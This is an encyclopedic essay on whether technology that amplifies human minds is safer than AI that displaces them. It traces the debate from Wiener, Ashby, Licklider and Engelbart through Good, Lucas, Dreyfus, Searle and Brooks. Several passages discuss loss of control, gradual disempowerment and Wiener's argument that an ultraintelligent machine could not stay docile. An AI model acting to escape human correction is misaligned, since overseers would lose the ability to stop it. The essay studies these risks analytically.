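# Whether technology that amplifies human minds is safer than technology that displaces them

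## Amplifying a mind, displacing a mind, and what "safer" can mean

Amplifying technology, also called augmentation, increases what a person can understand, judge or do while leaving the judging to them. Displacing technology takes over a person's labour or judgement, so that the person is no longer needed for it. Engineers, philosophers and economists have argued since the 1960s about which of the two computing should aim for. Much of the argument is about whether people with better tools are less dangerous, to themselves and to each other, than machines that work without them.

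Intelligence amplification (IA) is the programme of raising human intelligence with tools, interfaces or biology. Its supporters contrast it with artificial intelligence (AI). Douglas Engelbart set out an early version in 1962, when he proposed computers that extend human problem-solving. Cognitive enhancement is amplification that changes the person, through drugs, genetics or brain implants, rather than only their tools.

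Amplification and displacement are relations between a technology and a person, so nobody can tell them apart by inspecting the machine, and one object can stand in both relations at once. Consider a pocket calculator. A child who has not learned to add types in 7 + 5, copies down 12, and avoids learning the skill. An accountant with twenty years' practice uses the same model to total a column, finishes sooner, and keeps the skill, so would notice if the answer came out ten times too large. An employer buys one for the office, finds that a day's sums now take an hour, and dismisses the clerk who used to do them, who may never have touched the device.

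Descriptions of AI products often overlook that a system can't amplify or displace human abilities until someone uses it. For example, *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2025) quotes IBM researchers who want systems that "amplify and augment rather than displace human abilities".

### Three ways of drawing the line

Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, defines AI as a relation between a person and an artefact in which the artefact appears to perform some of the person's cognitive labour, meaning mental work that somebody would otherwise have to do. By this definition, an abacus or an alarm clock qualifies. She sorts these relations by their effect. Enhancement is beneficial and typically leaves the person with a new skill. Replacement is neutral and leaves existing skills alone. Displacement is harmful and brings deskilling, in which a person loses an ability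 by leaving it to a machine. She also considers how far the relation hides other people's work and whether the user can specify and check the result.

Guest treats the child with the calculator as a case of displacement, because the child uses the device to avoid learning addition and gets stuck when the numbers are too long for the display. As support, she cites schools that keep calculators away from young pupils, but no measurements of the pupils' numeracy. She classifies the accountant less consistently. In her text, she calls an adult's use of a calculator "likely enhancement", but in her summary table she lists it under replacement, because the adult gains speed and no new skill. Her categories don't settle whether speed alone counts as a benefit. Her closest case to the clerk is the human computers, many of them women, who calculated for NASA before electronic machines took over. She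 calls that displacement too, although at the changeover NASA still asked one of them, Katherine Johnson, to check the machine's trajectory.

Guest's scheme defines displacement as harmful, so it can't be used to ask whether displacement does harm. If displacement means only that a person is no longer needed for some piece of work, the harm still has to be shown. Few people regret the loss of the knocker-upper, who woke dockers by shooting peas at their windows. Guest herself classes the alarm clock as replacement, but she classes essay-writing by language models, image generation and chatbot companionship as displacement in every case. This is hard to reconcile with her starting point, since a practised writer and a schoolchild might use a chatbot differently, just as the accountant and the child use a calculator differently.

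David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, had earlier proposed a simpler test in *Will A.I. Harm Us?* (2016), an essay for the magazine Nautilus: take the device away and see what its user can do. His subject is the cognitive artifact, which Giardino (2025), in *Cognitive Artifacts*, defines as any artificial device designed to aid some mental process. Krakauer calls an artifact complementary if practice with it leaves something behind in the mind. Expert users of an abacus can put it aside and move imaginary beads. He calls an artifact competitive if its users, once deprived of it, are "no better than when we started", and he names the mechanical calculator and satellite navigation as examples. (Complementarity, in most writing on people and machines, means something else: that a person and a machine together do better than either alone.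 An accountant and a calculator may well be complementary in that sense, while the calculator stays competitive in Krakauer's.)

The removal test puts the child and the accountant in the same class, because the calculator has made neither of them better at arithmetic. But without it, the accountant can fall back on a skill she already had, which the child lacks. To detect this difference, one has to ask both whether the user is better without the device than she was before she had it, and whether she is worse than she would have been had she never owned it. The test does not cover the clerk, because she was never the user; if the calculator were taken away, her employer would have to hire her back.

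In a 2016 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher calls Krakauer's division useful but too blunt, and suspects that artifacts lie along a spectrum. He gives the counterexample of a notepad and pen, which do none of his thinking for him, though he thinks much better with them than without and has never outgrown them. Danaher also cites Donald Norman, whose 1991 paper Krakauer draws on. In Norman's view, cognitive artifacts change what the mind has to do rather than amplifying or replacing it. A to-do list, for example, replaces the task of remembering with the tasks of writing the list, keeping it, and looking at it. If Norman is right, "amplification" describes what the person and the tool achieve together, and how well the person does without the tool is a separate question.

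In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017), Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen distinguish cognitive outsourcing from cognitive transformation. In outsourcing, a person hands over a problem and gets back an answer. In transformation, the computer supplies new representations and operations that the person absorbs and then thinks with, as people earlier did with maps, algebra and musical notation. Their main example is a tool for designing fonts. A neural network learns to describe each letter, a 64 by 64 pixel image, with 40 numbers instead of 4,096. The tool averages these descriptions over a set of bold fonts and over a set of ordinary ones, then subtracts the ordinary average from the bold one. The difference is a direction, "bolder", in which a designer can push any font as far as she likes. She can also create her own direction, such as "more serif", by picking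 a few examples with serifs and a few without. Carter and Nielsen expect designers to start thinking in such directions, but they argue from examples and report no trial with designers.

By this standard, the child, the accountant and the employer are all outsourcing when they use the calculator, because they enter a sum and get back a number. That is bad for the child and harmless for the accountant. It is hardly new for the employer, who had outsourced his sums to the clerk for years. The distinction therefore describes how deeply a tool is involved in someone's thinking, but it is a poor guide to whom the tool harms.

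### A case on which they disagree

In 1978 Dan Bricklin, a student at Harvard Business School, watched a lecturer change one figure on a blackboard grid, then erase and rewrite every figure that depended on it. In response, he wrote VisiCalc, an electronic spreadsheet that went on sale in October 1979, according to the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*.

Carter and Nielsen list the spreadsheet among the programs whose operations users take into their own thinking, which makes it a case of transformation. The memories of VisiCalc's first registered owner, an accountant named Sneider, fit that description. In a broadcast carried by WUWM (2015), he recalled playing "the what-if game", asking what would happen if a client hired more people or charged a little less. The same program looks competitive on Krakauer's test, because without it no accountant could recalculate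 a thousand linked cells in her head. A defender might reply that the habit of thinking in scenarios would remain. Under Guest's categories, the program was probably enhancement for an accountant like Sneider, who gained a new skill, but it was displacement for the clerk who had kept the paper ledger.

None of these answers is wrong, because they address different questions. Carter and Nielsen ask whether a way of thinking has changed, Krakauer asks what a person can do unaided, and Guest asks whether a particular person has gained or lost. Anyone who calls a product "augmenting" should say which of these they mean, and for whom.

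### A task, a person, a society

The spreadsheet is also an example of how amplifying one worker can displace another. The radio programme Planet Money, whose figures the BBC repeats, counted 400,000 fewer accounting clerks in the United States than in 1980 and 600,000 more accountants. Cheaper calculation had raised demand for people who could say what to calculate. These before-and-after counts do not separate the effect of the spreadsheet from that of other changes in offices over the period, and they do not show how many clerks became accountants.

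In *Beyond Job Displacement*, the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson (2026) compare occupations across four decades of American data and report that accounting clerks' wages rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. MIT Sloan dates the change to 1980–2018. Software took over filing and simple arithmetic and left the harder reconciliations, so fewer people qualified for the job and those who did could ask for higher pay. Autor and Thompson also make a point that matters for definitions, which is that proofreading is a minor chore for a professor but a specialised skill for an editorial assistant. A program that proofreads well therefore saves the professor time and lowers the value of the assistant's skill.

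So the answer depends on how broadly one looks. The machine has almost entirely displaced people from the task of adding up columns. Among individuals, it amplified Sneider, raised the pay of some clerks, and put others out of work. Across a whole society, one would have to weigh 600,000 jobs against 400,000, and the two sets of jobs may not have gone to the same people. Autor and Thompson observe that new kinds of expertise usually benefit different workers from those whose expertise has lost its value.

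### Four meanings of "safer"

People who say that amplification is safer than displacement may have any of four dangers in mind, and a technology that reduces one can increase another.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop the AI systems they have built. A calculator poses no such risk, because it does nothing until someone presses a key. The worry is mainly about agents, which are AI systems that plan and act over many steps without a person approving each one, and about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Some writers recommend tool AI instead, which informs or assists a person but does not pursue goals on its own. The case for amplification here is that a person still makes the judgments and so can still say no.

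Misuse and conflict between people are a different matter, because the person who still does the judging may intend harm. Software that helps a chemist understand toxins can help a poisoner as well as a doctor. Nielsen (2024), who had argued for cognitive transformation seven years earlier, writes that a deeper understanding of the world enables technologies with ever more power "to both improve and damage the world". Amplification also enlarges honest mistakes, even when no machine is out of control and nobody has been replaced. The BBC recounts that JP Morgan, for example, lost $6bn in part because a spreadsheet divided a risk indicator by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the risks look half their true size.

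Krakauer worries about the erosion of human competence. He writes that he fears an "aggressive App" that takes over the sense of direction or the choice of a meal, rather than HAL, the murderous computer in the film *2001*. Such an app might obey every instruction and still leave its users less able to run their own lives. Deskilling is one form of this erosion. Another is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation over one's own correct judgement, as when the accountant sees a total that looks wrong and writes it down anyway. Psychologists and engineers have studied both since the 1980s. Erosion can also contribute to loss of control, because people who have forgotten how to do a job may struggle to take it back from a machine. Guest quotes a 1998 remark that a cosmonaut reduced to watching the instruments may lose the skills needed in an emergency.

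The remaining danger is to people's livelihoods and political power. The dismissed clerk has lost an income, and a society of dismissed clerks might lose political power too. Autor and Thompson argue that if machines stripped human expertise of its economic value, the main problem would be keeping democracy stable without a labour market that spreads income widely. Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence as institutions stop needing human work and consent, and it could happen even if machines never disobeyed anyone. Amplification protects against it only if most people are amplified. If only a few are, such as the accountant, and they no longer need the rest, the clerk is no better off.

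### The futility and perversity claims

Those who would have computing amplify people and leave them in charge have rested their case on two claims about the alternative.

The futility claim is that attempts to build minds that replace human ones will fail. If it is true, the money and talent spent on these attempts are wasted, and computing can instead deliver better tools for people.

The perversity claim is that replacing human minds is wrong or self-defeating even if it succeeds. The machines could do everything their builders promised and still leave the people they were meant to serve with less skill, less income or less say over their own affairs.

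## Two programmes for the computer, 1948 to 1968

Some of the people who first proposed to amplify human minds expected machines to outthink humans one day, so they did not rely on the futility claim. They also said little about danger. The best-known early warnings about machines that make decisions came from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who belonged to neither programme.

### Wiener on machines that decide

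Norbert Wiener, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked during the Second World War on predicting the path of aircraft for anti-aircraft guns. He later founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Cybernetics* (1948) he saw only "a very slight hope" that the understanding gained from the new science would outweigh its contribution to the concentration of power.

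In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) took these worries to general readers. The 1954 revision discusses a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, which a Dominican friar named Dubarle had imagined in a review of *Cybernetics*. It would collect data on production, markets and public opinion and work out the best political decision. Wiener thought it far too crude to seize power by itself. He feared that some group of people would use it to control everyone else, or that politicians would come to govern as mechanically as if they had one. Besides this danger of misuse, Wiener expected displacement at work, and predicted that demand for purely repetitive factory labour would stop abruptly and for good.

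In the same book, Wiener warned against handing responsibility for a choice to a machine, a theme that Joseph Weizenbaum took up in 1976. Wiener wrote that a machine that can learn need not decide as its owners would have.

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) gives the example of a program that played checkers. It scored each possible move by a weighted sum of factors such as pieces won and freedom to move. From time to time it stopped playing, reviewed its past games, worked out which weights best fitted the won games, and resumed with those. After 10 to 20 hours of this it could beat the man who had programmed it. Wiener argued that this refuted the common belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it, along with the reassuring conclusion that people can always step in.

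Wiener's main concern was speed. People may be able to understand any machine they build, but only after it has finished the job. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner could have switched the factory off, but he didn't know that he needed to. Wiener compared him to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but falls over because he can't sense where his limbs are. So human understanding of a machine has to keep pace with the machine's performance. Where it can't, people need to be sure that the purpose they gave the machine is the one they really want.

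This argument also counts against a simple version of the case for amplification. A person who makes the final decision but needs an hour to see what the machine did in a second is in the same position as the factory owner.

### Ashby's amplifier

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wanted a machine that surpassed its designer, and thought he could show how to build one. Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, started from the complaint that people had built a civilisation beyond their understanding, which was getting out of hand. No genius would rescue them, since tests had found nobody with an IQ above 200. But the Romans had not solved their engineering problems by breeding stronger slaves either. A modern workman commands a thousand horsepower with muscles that supply about a tenth of one, and Ashby calculated that an amplifier of the same ratio would give a brain-worker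 an IQ of a million. (The figure means little, because an IQ score places a person within a population and can't be multiplied like horsepower.)

His argument has three steps.

1. Solving a problem means selecting an answer. Producing candidates is easy. A doodling child may write down a correct equation of trigonometry by accident, and Ashby worked out that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, read as a code of left and right turns, spell one out more than a hundred thousand times a second. The child is no mathematician because she will write the false versions just as readily.

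2. Selection can be amplified by doing it in two stages. A man who knows two plumbers decides to ring Green and not Brown. This is a choice between two options, or one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits, since a choice among *n* equally likely options amounts to log₂ *n* bits. One bit from him has set off 15.6 bits of selecting.

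3. If solving is selecting, and selecting can be amplified, then so can the power to solve problems. A machine can therefore be more selective than the person who built it.

Suppose, for example, that an engineer can judge 50 bridge designs in a week. Picking the best of them is a selection of about 5.6 bits. If a filter that passes one design in 1,000 first narrows 50,000 designs to 50 for her to judge, it adds about 10 bits. Together, she and the filter make a selection of about 15.6 bits and cover a thousand times as many designs in the same week.

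The filter helps only if somebody can state a test for it to apply, and stating the test is easier than finding the answer. It must also keep the good designs. If it throws out the best one a tenth of the time, the engineer will miss that design at least that often, however sound her judgement, and she won't know, because she sees only the 50 that got through.

Ashby's argument doesn't require a human to make the final selection. The engineer comes last, after the machine has screened, but in Ashby's own examples the human usually comes first and somebody or something else finishes the job, as when a company's directors appoint a personnel manager who then hires the staff. The machine he proposed also works this way. Its designer lists the conditions he wants in society, for which Ashby suggests fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten crimes of violence a week and at least £500 a year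 for every family. The designer then connects the machine to the economy, which it disturbs at random until all the conditions hold. It rejects one state of society after another "without further reference to the designer".

Ashby had already built a small device on this principle, the Homeostat. It consisted of four boxes of electrical components that acted on one another. If its four needles did not settle at the centre, it kept switching to another of about 300,000 random settings until they did.

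Ashby used "amplification" both for devices like the engineer's filter, which amplifies her, and for devices like his economic machine, which displaces the people who would otherwise have made economic policy. When Vernor Vinge wrote of intelligence amplification (IA) in 1993, he meant people with greater powers. The bibliography *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972* lists the paper in *Automata Studies*, a volume edited by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, who had just helped to launch the rival programme of artificial intelligence.

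Wiener's point about purposes applies directly to Ashby's list of conditions. A government could satisfy all three by conscripting the unemployed and imprisoning young men on suspicion, and the machine would stop there because the list contains no other conditions. Ashby himself worried about whether the search would ever end. With a thousand quantities to set and a hundred possible values for each, trying every combination at one a second would take about 10¹⁹⁹³ years. If each quantity could be set independently, the search would need only 100,000 trials and take little more than a day. He thought real economies lay somewhere between these extremes. He also suggested searching in a model of the economy, which would spare the population the failed trials, though the reason he gave was speed.

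### Licklider's interim

In the spring and summer of 1957, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider tried to keep track of how he spent his working hours. He reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He looked things up, calculated, plotted graphs, and taught an assistant to plot them. Once he compared six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, and no two of the experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He needed several hours to make the results comparable, and then saw the answer within a few seconds. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he often chose problems because the clerical work looked manageable.

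This record covers only one man, who kept it himself and left it incomplete because record-keeping had become his main activity. Taken at face value, it implies that a clerical machine could have let him do at most between six and seven times as much, because even if it had done all the preparatory work instantly, the thinking would still have taken 15% of the original time. Any further gain would have required the machine to take over some of the thinking.

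Licklider proposed a division of labour. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also deal with very unlikely events, because many such events together are too probable to neglect. Computers would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, draw the graphs and simulate the consequences. He distinguished this partnership from the large military control systems of his day, in which the remaining operators did whatever engineers had failed to automate and were there, he wrote, "more to help than to be helped". In this report's terms, those systems had displaced the operators' colleagues.

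Licklider did not expect the partnership to last. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", but he conceded, to avoid an argument with enthusiasts for artificial intelligence, that machines alone would probably do most of the thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that it would be 1980 before machines could do much military problem-solving by themselves. On that estimate, Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, then added that the fifteen might be "10 or 500".

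Licklider's concession makes symbiosis an interim stage, which weakens any promise of safety one might read into the scheme. If people set the goals and judge the results only because machines are not yet good at it, the arrangement gives no reason for people to keep doing so once machines improve. Licklider offered no such reason, though he expected the interim to be the most creative and exciting period in human history.

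Within a few months of each other, Licklider and Wiener both identified the speed of computers relative to people as an obstacle, but they drew different lessons from it. Licklider was concerned with cost. A large computer was too fast and too expensive to sit waiting for one person, so his remedy was to share it among many users. Wiener thought the difference in speed could leave a person unable to tell when something was going wrong. Time-sharing doesn't solve that problem, because letting more people use a machine doesn't help any of them understand it faster.

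### Engelbart's system

Licklider divided the work between a person and a machine, but Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, thought the person had never worked unaided. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report for the Air Force, treated a human being as part of a system that also includes language, artifacts, methods and the training to use them. An educated adult multiplying two large numbers, for example, uses a notation, a pencil, a procedure and years of schooling, and could hardly do it without them. Engelbart reasoned that people perceive and act on the world only through limited senses and motor channels, and that one should study how they reach their present effectiveness before trying to raise it.

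Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick and wrote with it to show how much depends on the tool. The writing was slow and clumsy. He asked how civilisation would have developed if people with the same brains had never had a handier writing tool. They would have made fewer notes, drafts and calculations, and would probably have developed different ways of thinking about anything too long to remember. The brick demonstrates only that a bad tool slows writing, but the rest is a reasonable inference. The same reasoning applies to better tools. Engelbart imagined a writing machine that let its user assemble new drafts from pieces of old ones. The user would type faster and also start to compose differently, trying arrangements that had been too much trouble before.

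Engelbart's aim was therefore broader than relief from clerical work. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) defined augmentation as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it as far as needed, and find solutions. This included both quicker and better understanding. Carter and Nielsen's concept of cognitive transformation, 55 years later, is closely related.

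Engelbart planned to get there by starting with the people who build the tools. Programmers and researchers would make tools that improved their own work, then use those to make the next ones, an approach he later called bootstrapping. In December 1968, at a conference in San Francisco, his group gave a 90-minute live demonstration of the system it had been using. Engelbart edited text on a screen with a mouse, followed links between documents, and worked on a shared text with colleagues some 30 miles away, whom the audience could see by video. The demonstration proved that the system ran, but it did not measure whether people solved harder problems with it than they could have without it.

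### Machines that would not need a partner

The other programme had a name before Licklider or Engelbart published. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for money to bring ten men together for two months. They started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. The main obstacle, in their view, was that nobody yet knew how to write programs that made full use of existing computers. They described what the machines should be able to do but did not discuss who would use them.

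The split from cybernetics was partly personal. The encyclopedia article *Dartmouth workshop* reports that McCarthy wanted to avoid having to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. Still, the two programmes were never far apart. According to a note on the article *Douglas Carl Engelbart*, artificial intelligence was a very hot topic at Engelbart's institute.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, took the goal of machine intelligence furthest. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, though most writers date it to 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The paper grew out of talks. According to Good's note, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he gave the first in October 1962, the same month as Engelbart's report.

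Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but no one did.

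In both Good's intelligence explosion and Engelbart's bootstrapping, a product improves the process that makes the next product. But in Engelbart's version people have to learn each new tool before they can build its successor, so the speed of human learning limits the loop, as it does not in Good's. Engelbart's loop looks considerably safer by Wiener's test of whether understanding keeps up with performance, although competing groups may not wait until their members have learned each tool properly.

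In 1960, some years before Good published his proviso, Wiener had also given a reason to doubt it. He wrote that slavery is self-contradictory as well as cruel, because the master wants a slave who is both intelligent and subservient, and complete intelligence and complete subservience don't go together. He thought that clever Greek slaves must often have ruled their Roman masters. By his reasoning, an ultraintelligent machine could not remain docile.

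### How far the early case was about safety

Licklider argued for amplification because it was useful. A person and a computer together would perform intellectual operations far more effectively than a person alone, and machines could not yet manage without people. The nearest he came to a safety measure was leaving unlikely events to people, which protects against a breakdown in the machine's routine but not against a machine with the wrong goal. He also recommended the partnership for war, writing that a commander might have ten minutes for a critical decision and ought to be able to talk to the computer. Wiener considered a learning machine that made such decisions itself, and noted that it would have to train on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules while the country was destroyed. Having Licklider's commander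 supervise the machine would help only if he could notice the difference within ten minutes.

Engelbart did care about survival. The Doug Engelbart Institute says he long believed that better tools for knowledge work would be crucial to the future of humanity. He saw a threat in the growing complexity and urgency of human problems. Much the same threat moved Ashby to propose a machine that runs the economy, and Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to meet it. All three thought that human minds were too weak for the world they had made. That premise supports amplification and displacement equally well, so it can't show that one is safer than the other.

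Wiener's and Engelbart's ideas could have been combined into a safety argument for amplification. Wiener thought people had to understand their machines in time to correct them, and Engelbart was working on tools for understanding complicated things sooner and better. If such tools improved people's understanding of machines faster than the machines improved, they would reduce the risk of losing control. They would do nothing about Wiener's older fear, that some people would use machines to rule others, and might well increase that danger, since a would-be ruler can buy the same tools. Wiener also did not think any machine would relieve people of the effort. In a passage of *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964) quoted by The Marginalian (2019), he predicted an ever harder struggle against the limits of human intelligence, not a "comfortable hammock" where robot slaves wait on us.

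## The claim that artificial minds cannot be built, from 1961

I. J. Good expected someone to build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. From 1961, a series of writers argued that nobody ever would, or at least not with the computers and methods of their day. Some deny that a machine could have a mind, while others deny that it could do a mind's work. Only the second claim, if true, would settle the question in favor of amplification, because a machine without a mind could still take people's jobs or get out of control.

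### Sentences a machine cannot prove

J. R. Lucas, a philosopher at Oxford, started from a theorem that Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules for deriving further statements. For any such system that includes simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence that amounts to "this sentence cannot be proved in this system". If the system proved the sentence, it would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore can't prove the sentence, so what the sentence states is true.

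Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued as follows.

1. A machine that follows definite rules corresponds to a formal system, because anyone with enough paper could write out its operations as steps in a proof.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a Gödel sentence that it can't produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
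4. So no such machine is a complete model of a human mind.

Adding the sentence to the machine's axioms doesn't help, because the enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence of its own.

The weak point is step 3. Gödel's reasoning establishes that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that the sentence is true, a person has to know that the system is consistent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Hilary Putnam had raised this problem with Lucas before the paper appeared. If the system is supposed to be the person's own mind, she would have to know that her mathematical beliefs contain no hidden contradiction. Lucas replied that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they withdraw on noticing them. They often do, but that doesn't guarantee that no mistakes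 are left. Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that people might be machines too complicated for anyone to work out their Gödel sentence.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and recast it in 1994. Suppose a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning. She knows her reasoning is sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that she is F. She therefore knows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But F′ can't prove that sentence, and on the assumption that she is F, she can prove only what F′ can. Penrose concluded that no formal system captures her reasoning.

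David Chalmers objected that a mathematician can't know her own reasoning to be sound, and tried to show that assuming she can leads to a contradiction by itself. Drew McDermott pointed out that for eleven years mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's faulty 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map. Penrose answered that people can correct such errors, and that only what mathematicians find "unassailably" true matters. McDermott thought this category too vague to support the argument. *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* (Krajewski, 2020) offers general theorems against both versions of the argument. Gödel himself concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that nobody can ever solve.

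Even if the argument were sound, it would do little to support the case against displacement. Lucas conceded that machines might outdo people in nearly all respects, and called the question they could not answer "rather niggling". He allowed that engineers might one day make something with a mind of its own, though he would not have called it a machine. Penrose went further and claimed that consciousness arises from quantum processes in the brain that no computer reproduces. He would still have to show that tasks such as writing a contract or planning a war depend on those processes.

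### Skill that nobody can write down

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation (Dreyfus, 1965). He asked what a digital computer could be programmed to do, and was impatient with colleagues who debated whether robots could fall in love. His question made his claims testable, as were those of his main target, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. Simon had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus reported that in 1960 a ten-year-old novice had beaten a chess program by Simon and his colleagues in 35 moves.

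Dreyfus reasoned as follows.

1. A digital computer works on separate, unambiguous items according to explicit rules.
2. In everyday situations, the meaning of each item depends on its context, and the context depends on the items.
3. People manage because they settle only as much as the task requires and leave the rest vague. A program can't do this. It must either fix each meaning in isolation, which makes it crude, or chase the connections round in a circle.
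4. So digital computers can't do what people do in everyday situations.

He gave an example from chess. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead and who has the initiative, and some of these depend in turn on which pieces are in danger.

This circularity is less of a problem than Dreyfus thought. Suppose that x is 1 plus half of y, and y is 1 plus half of x. Neither can be settled first, but a computer that starts with both at 0 and keeps recalculating gets 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and approaches 2. A modern language model treats words in a loosely similar way. It represents each word as a list of numbers and revises the lists based on one another at each layer, so no word needs a final meaning before the rest.

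Events have also gone against Dreyfus's predictions. He said digital computers could handle chess and go "to only a small extent", and he called everyday language "totally intractable". An MIT program beat him at chess in 1967, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the best go players in 2016. Language models, which also run on digital computers, now translate, hold conversations and guess riddles.

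Dreyfus was right about the narrower claim that programmers would not reach everyday understanding by writing down rules. Thirty years later, Brooks (1996), in *The Computer Scientist as Toolsmith II*, observed that expert systems, programs built from specialists' rules, became extremely hard to maintain at around 2,500 to 3,000 rules. Dreyfus had also approved of Claude Shannon's suggestion that language and pattern recognition might need a computer whose individual components have no easily described function. That is a fair description of a neural network. Dreyfus concluded that such a machine could not be a digital computer, and did not foresee that engineers would use digital computers to simulate one.

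Dreyfus emphasized the body more in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that people know what matters in a situation because they have bodies, needs and an upbringing among other people, and that a programmer can't supply any of these as a list of facts. A language model has no body, but it learns from text written by people who have one. Testing is the way to find out how much of their know-how the text conveys.

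### The Chinese Room

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, granted that a machine might answer questions as well as a person does, and asked whether it would then understand them. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the characters by their shapes, follows the rules, and passes out other characters, which the people outside read as good answers. Searle does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese. He concluded that running a program, whatever the program, isn't enough for understanding.

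Searle's critics replied that he is only one part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rule book and notes may understand Chinese even if the man doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. The critics can reply that his head would then contain a second system whose knowledge he can't access, and that his own ignorance doesn't settle what that system understands. No test of performance can decide between them, because Searle stipulates that the answers are as good as a native speaker's.

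For the same reason, a clerk who handles Chinese correspondence could still lose her job even if the Chinese room argument is right, because her employer could replace her with the room. A machine that lacks understanding can also be unsafe, as when Wiener's bottle factory bankrupts its owner.

### Guessing the explanation

In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Erik Larson returned to the question of how machines perform. He used the nineteenth-century philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of reasoning into three kinds. Deduction applies a rule to a case, and induction generalises from many cases. Abduction, or inference to the best explanation, is a guess at what would account for a particular fact. A woman who comes home to a smashed vase and paw prints on the shelf concludes that the cat did it, though no rule gives her this answer and she has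 no set of past cases to generalise from.

Larson argued that general intelligence depends on abduction. In his view, hand-written rules produce only deduction, machine learning produces only induction, and combining the two does not produce abduction. Because nobody has a theory of how to program abduction, he concluded that present methods are not progress toward general intelligence. He did not claim that such a machine is impossible, but he thought it would require a scientific discovery whose timing nobody can plan.

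The difficulty is the step from "nobody has a theory" to "no machine built by present methods can do it". People acquired the ability to guess explanations through natural selection, which requires no theory of guessing. Training a network might produce the same ability without one. If Larson's argument is sound, trained systems will keep failing at unfamiliar problems whose rules they have to discover, and this can be tested.

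### Brooks's bet

Frederick Brooks, who had led the development of IBM's System/360 computers, made a different claim in his 1996 paper, the text of a 1994 lecture. He wrote "IA > AI", meaning that at any given level of technology, a mind and a machine together can beat a machine that imitates a mind by itself. He thought a computer might one day defeat the world chess champion. If it did, he wanted the champion to play it again with the help of a good chess tool, and he would bet on the champion. Dreyfus had imagined much the same partnership in 1965.

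Brooks could be right however good machines become, because a person working with a machine can also use any improvement in it. Testing his claim therefore requires comparing a machine alone with a person using an equally good machine on the same tasks. A machine outperforming unaided people is not evidence against him, nor does it support his claim if people do better with machines than without them.

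A person can match a machine by accepting all its answers, but the pair can do worse than the machine alone if she overrules it at the wrong times. Suppose the machine is right with probability p, and she corrects a share c of its wrong answers and mistakenly overrules a share w of its right ones. The pair is then right with probability p(1 − w) + (1 − p)c, which exceeds p only if c/w is greater than p/(1 − p). When the machine is right 80% of the time, she must be more than four times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overrule a right one. When it is right 99% of the time, she must be more than 99 times as likely. The same person can therefore improve a mediocre machine's results and make an excellent one's worse, and trials of human–machine teams have found both outcomes. This calculation leaves out choosing the problem, where she may contribute more than she does by checking the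 answer.

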